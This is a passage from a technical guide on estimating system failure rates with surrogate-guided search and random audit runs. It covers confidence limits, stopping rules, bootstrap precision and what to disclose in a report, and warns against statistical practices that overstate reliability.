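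Renganathan and Booth (2026) return to importance sampling, but instead of splitting the runs, they use every run both to train the surrogate and to estimate the failure rate. After each round they update q, and they weight each run by p(x) divided by the average of all the q's so far, where each q counts in proportion to the number of runs drawn from it. They also mix the operating distribution into q so that the search keeps sampling the whole space. They report better accuracy than earlier methods. Their proof that the search reaches every failure region assumes unlimited runs, so a tester who can run only a few tests still needs to check the regions the surrogate steers the search away from.

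### Random audit runs

Random audit runs provide that check. The tester finalizes the flagged group, then runs a random sample of the configurations outside it, regardless of what the surrogate predicts.

If n audit runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate outside the flagged group is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs, this limit is 13.9%, or about 125 of the 900 unflagged configurations. If the one unflagged failure in the example had been a pass, the estimated failure rate for the whole pool would be 6%. But the unflagged group could still contain twice as many failures as the flagged group, and the overall rate could be about 18.5%. With the example's actual result of one failure in 20, the limit for the unflagged group rises to 21.6%.

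Lowering the limit takes many more runs. A hundred audit runs with no failures bring it down to 3.0%, or about 27 configurations, and cost $16,800 at Zero Energy's median price. The limit holds however the failures are distributed across the configurations, because it depends only on drawing the audit runs at random and scoring them correctly.

An audit gives a limit on the failure rate in real use only if the tester draws the more common configurations more often. The limit also stops holding if the tester changes the flagged group after seeing the audit results. Suppose one of 20 audit runs fails, the tester refits the surrogate with that result, and the failing configuration moves into the flagged group. The other 19 runs don't count as a clean audit, because they contain no failures only as a result of that move. The tester needs a new random sample after such a change.

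A failure found in the audit is useful for the search because it shows where the surrogate was wrong. Before drawing a new audit sample, the tester should run similar configurations and check the kernel and its inputs.

### When to stop

A system's errors can all lie in inputs that nobody has tried, as with Bull's narrow failures. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that tests based only on the system's outputs can't rule this out without covering a large part of the input space. A stopping rule should therefore aim for a stated limit on the failure rate.

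The search and the audit need separate stopping rules. The search can stop when new runs barely change the flagged group or the predicted failure rate. The tester should fix the size of the audit beforehand, based on the highest acceptable failure rate. For a limit of 5% outside the flagged group, the audit needs 59 runs without a failure.

The tester must not keep repeating an audit until it finds no failures. If the true failure rate is 5%, an audit of 59 runs has about a 5% chance of finding none. With five such audits, the chance that at least one finds none is 22%. After a failure, the tester can honestly either report the higher estimated rate or change the system, audit the new version and report both results.

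Berrada and colleagues calculate the precision of a LURE estimate from a single search by resampling its weighted results many times and measuring the spread. Their approximate 95% intervals for the size of the error were right 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most cases once the search had at least 100 runs. This calculation can't justify stopping when every run has passed, because every resample then gives zero, and the calculated error is zero whether there were five runs or 500.

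### What to disclose

Readers can't interpret a failure rate from a surrogate search without knowing how the tester chose the runs. For the example in this section, a sufficient statement could be quite short:

The pool contained 1,000 configurations, weighted equally. A surrogate flagged 100 as probable failures, and we kept that group unchanged from then on. We tested a random sample of 20 configurations from each group, a size set in advance. Of these, 12 flagged configurations and 1 unflagged configuration failed. The estimated failure rate for the whole pool is 10.5%, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate for the unflagged group alone is 21.6%.

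The full report should also give the failure threshold, the number of attempts per configuration, how the testers built the pool and how they handled crashed runs. It should list the training runs separately from the random ones, including any audit that the testers later repeated. If the estimate uses weights, readers need the selection probabilities and the largest weight. If it averages the surrogate's predictions, they need the kernel settings and the prior mean. They also need the names of any earlier models whose results went into that estimate, and the estimate those results gave before the first new run.
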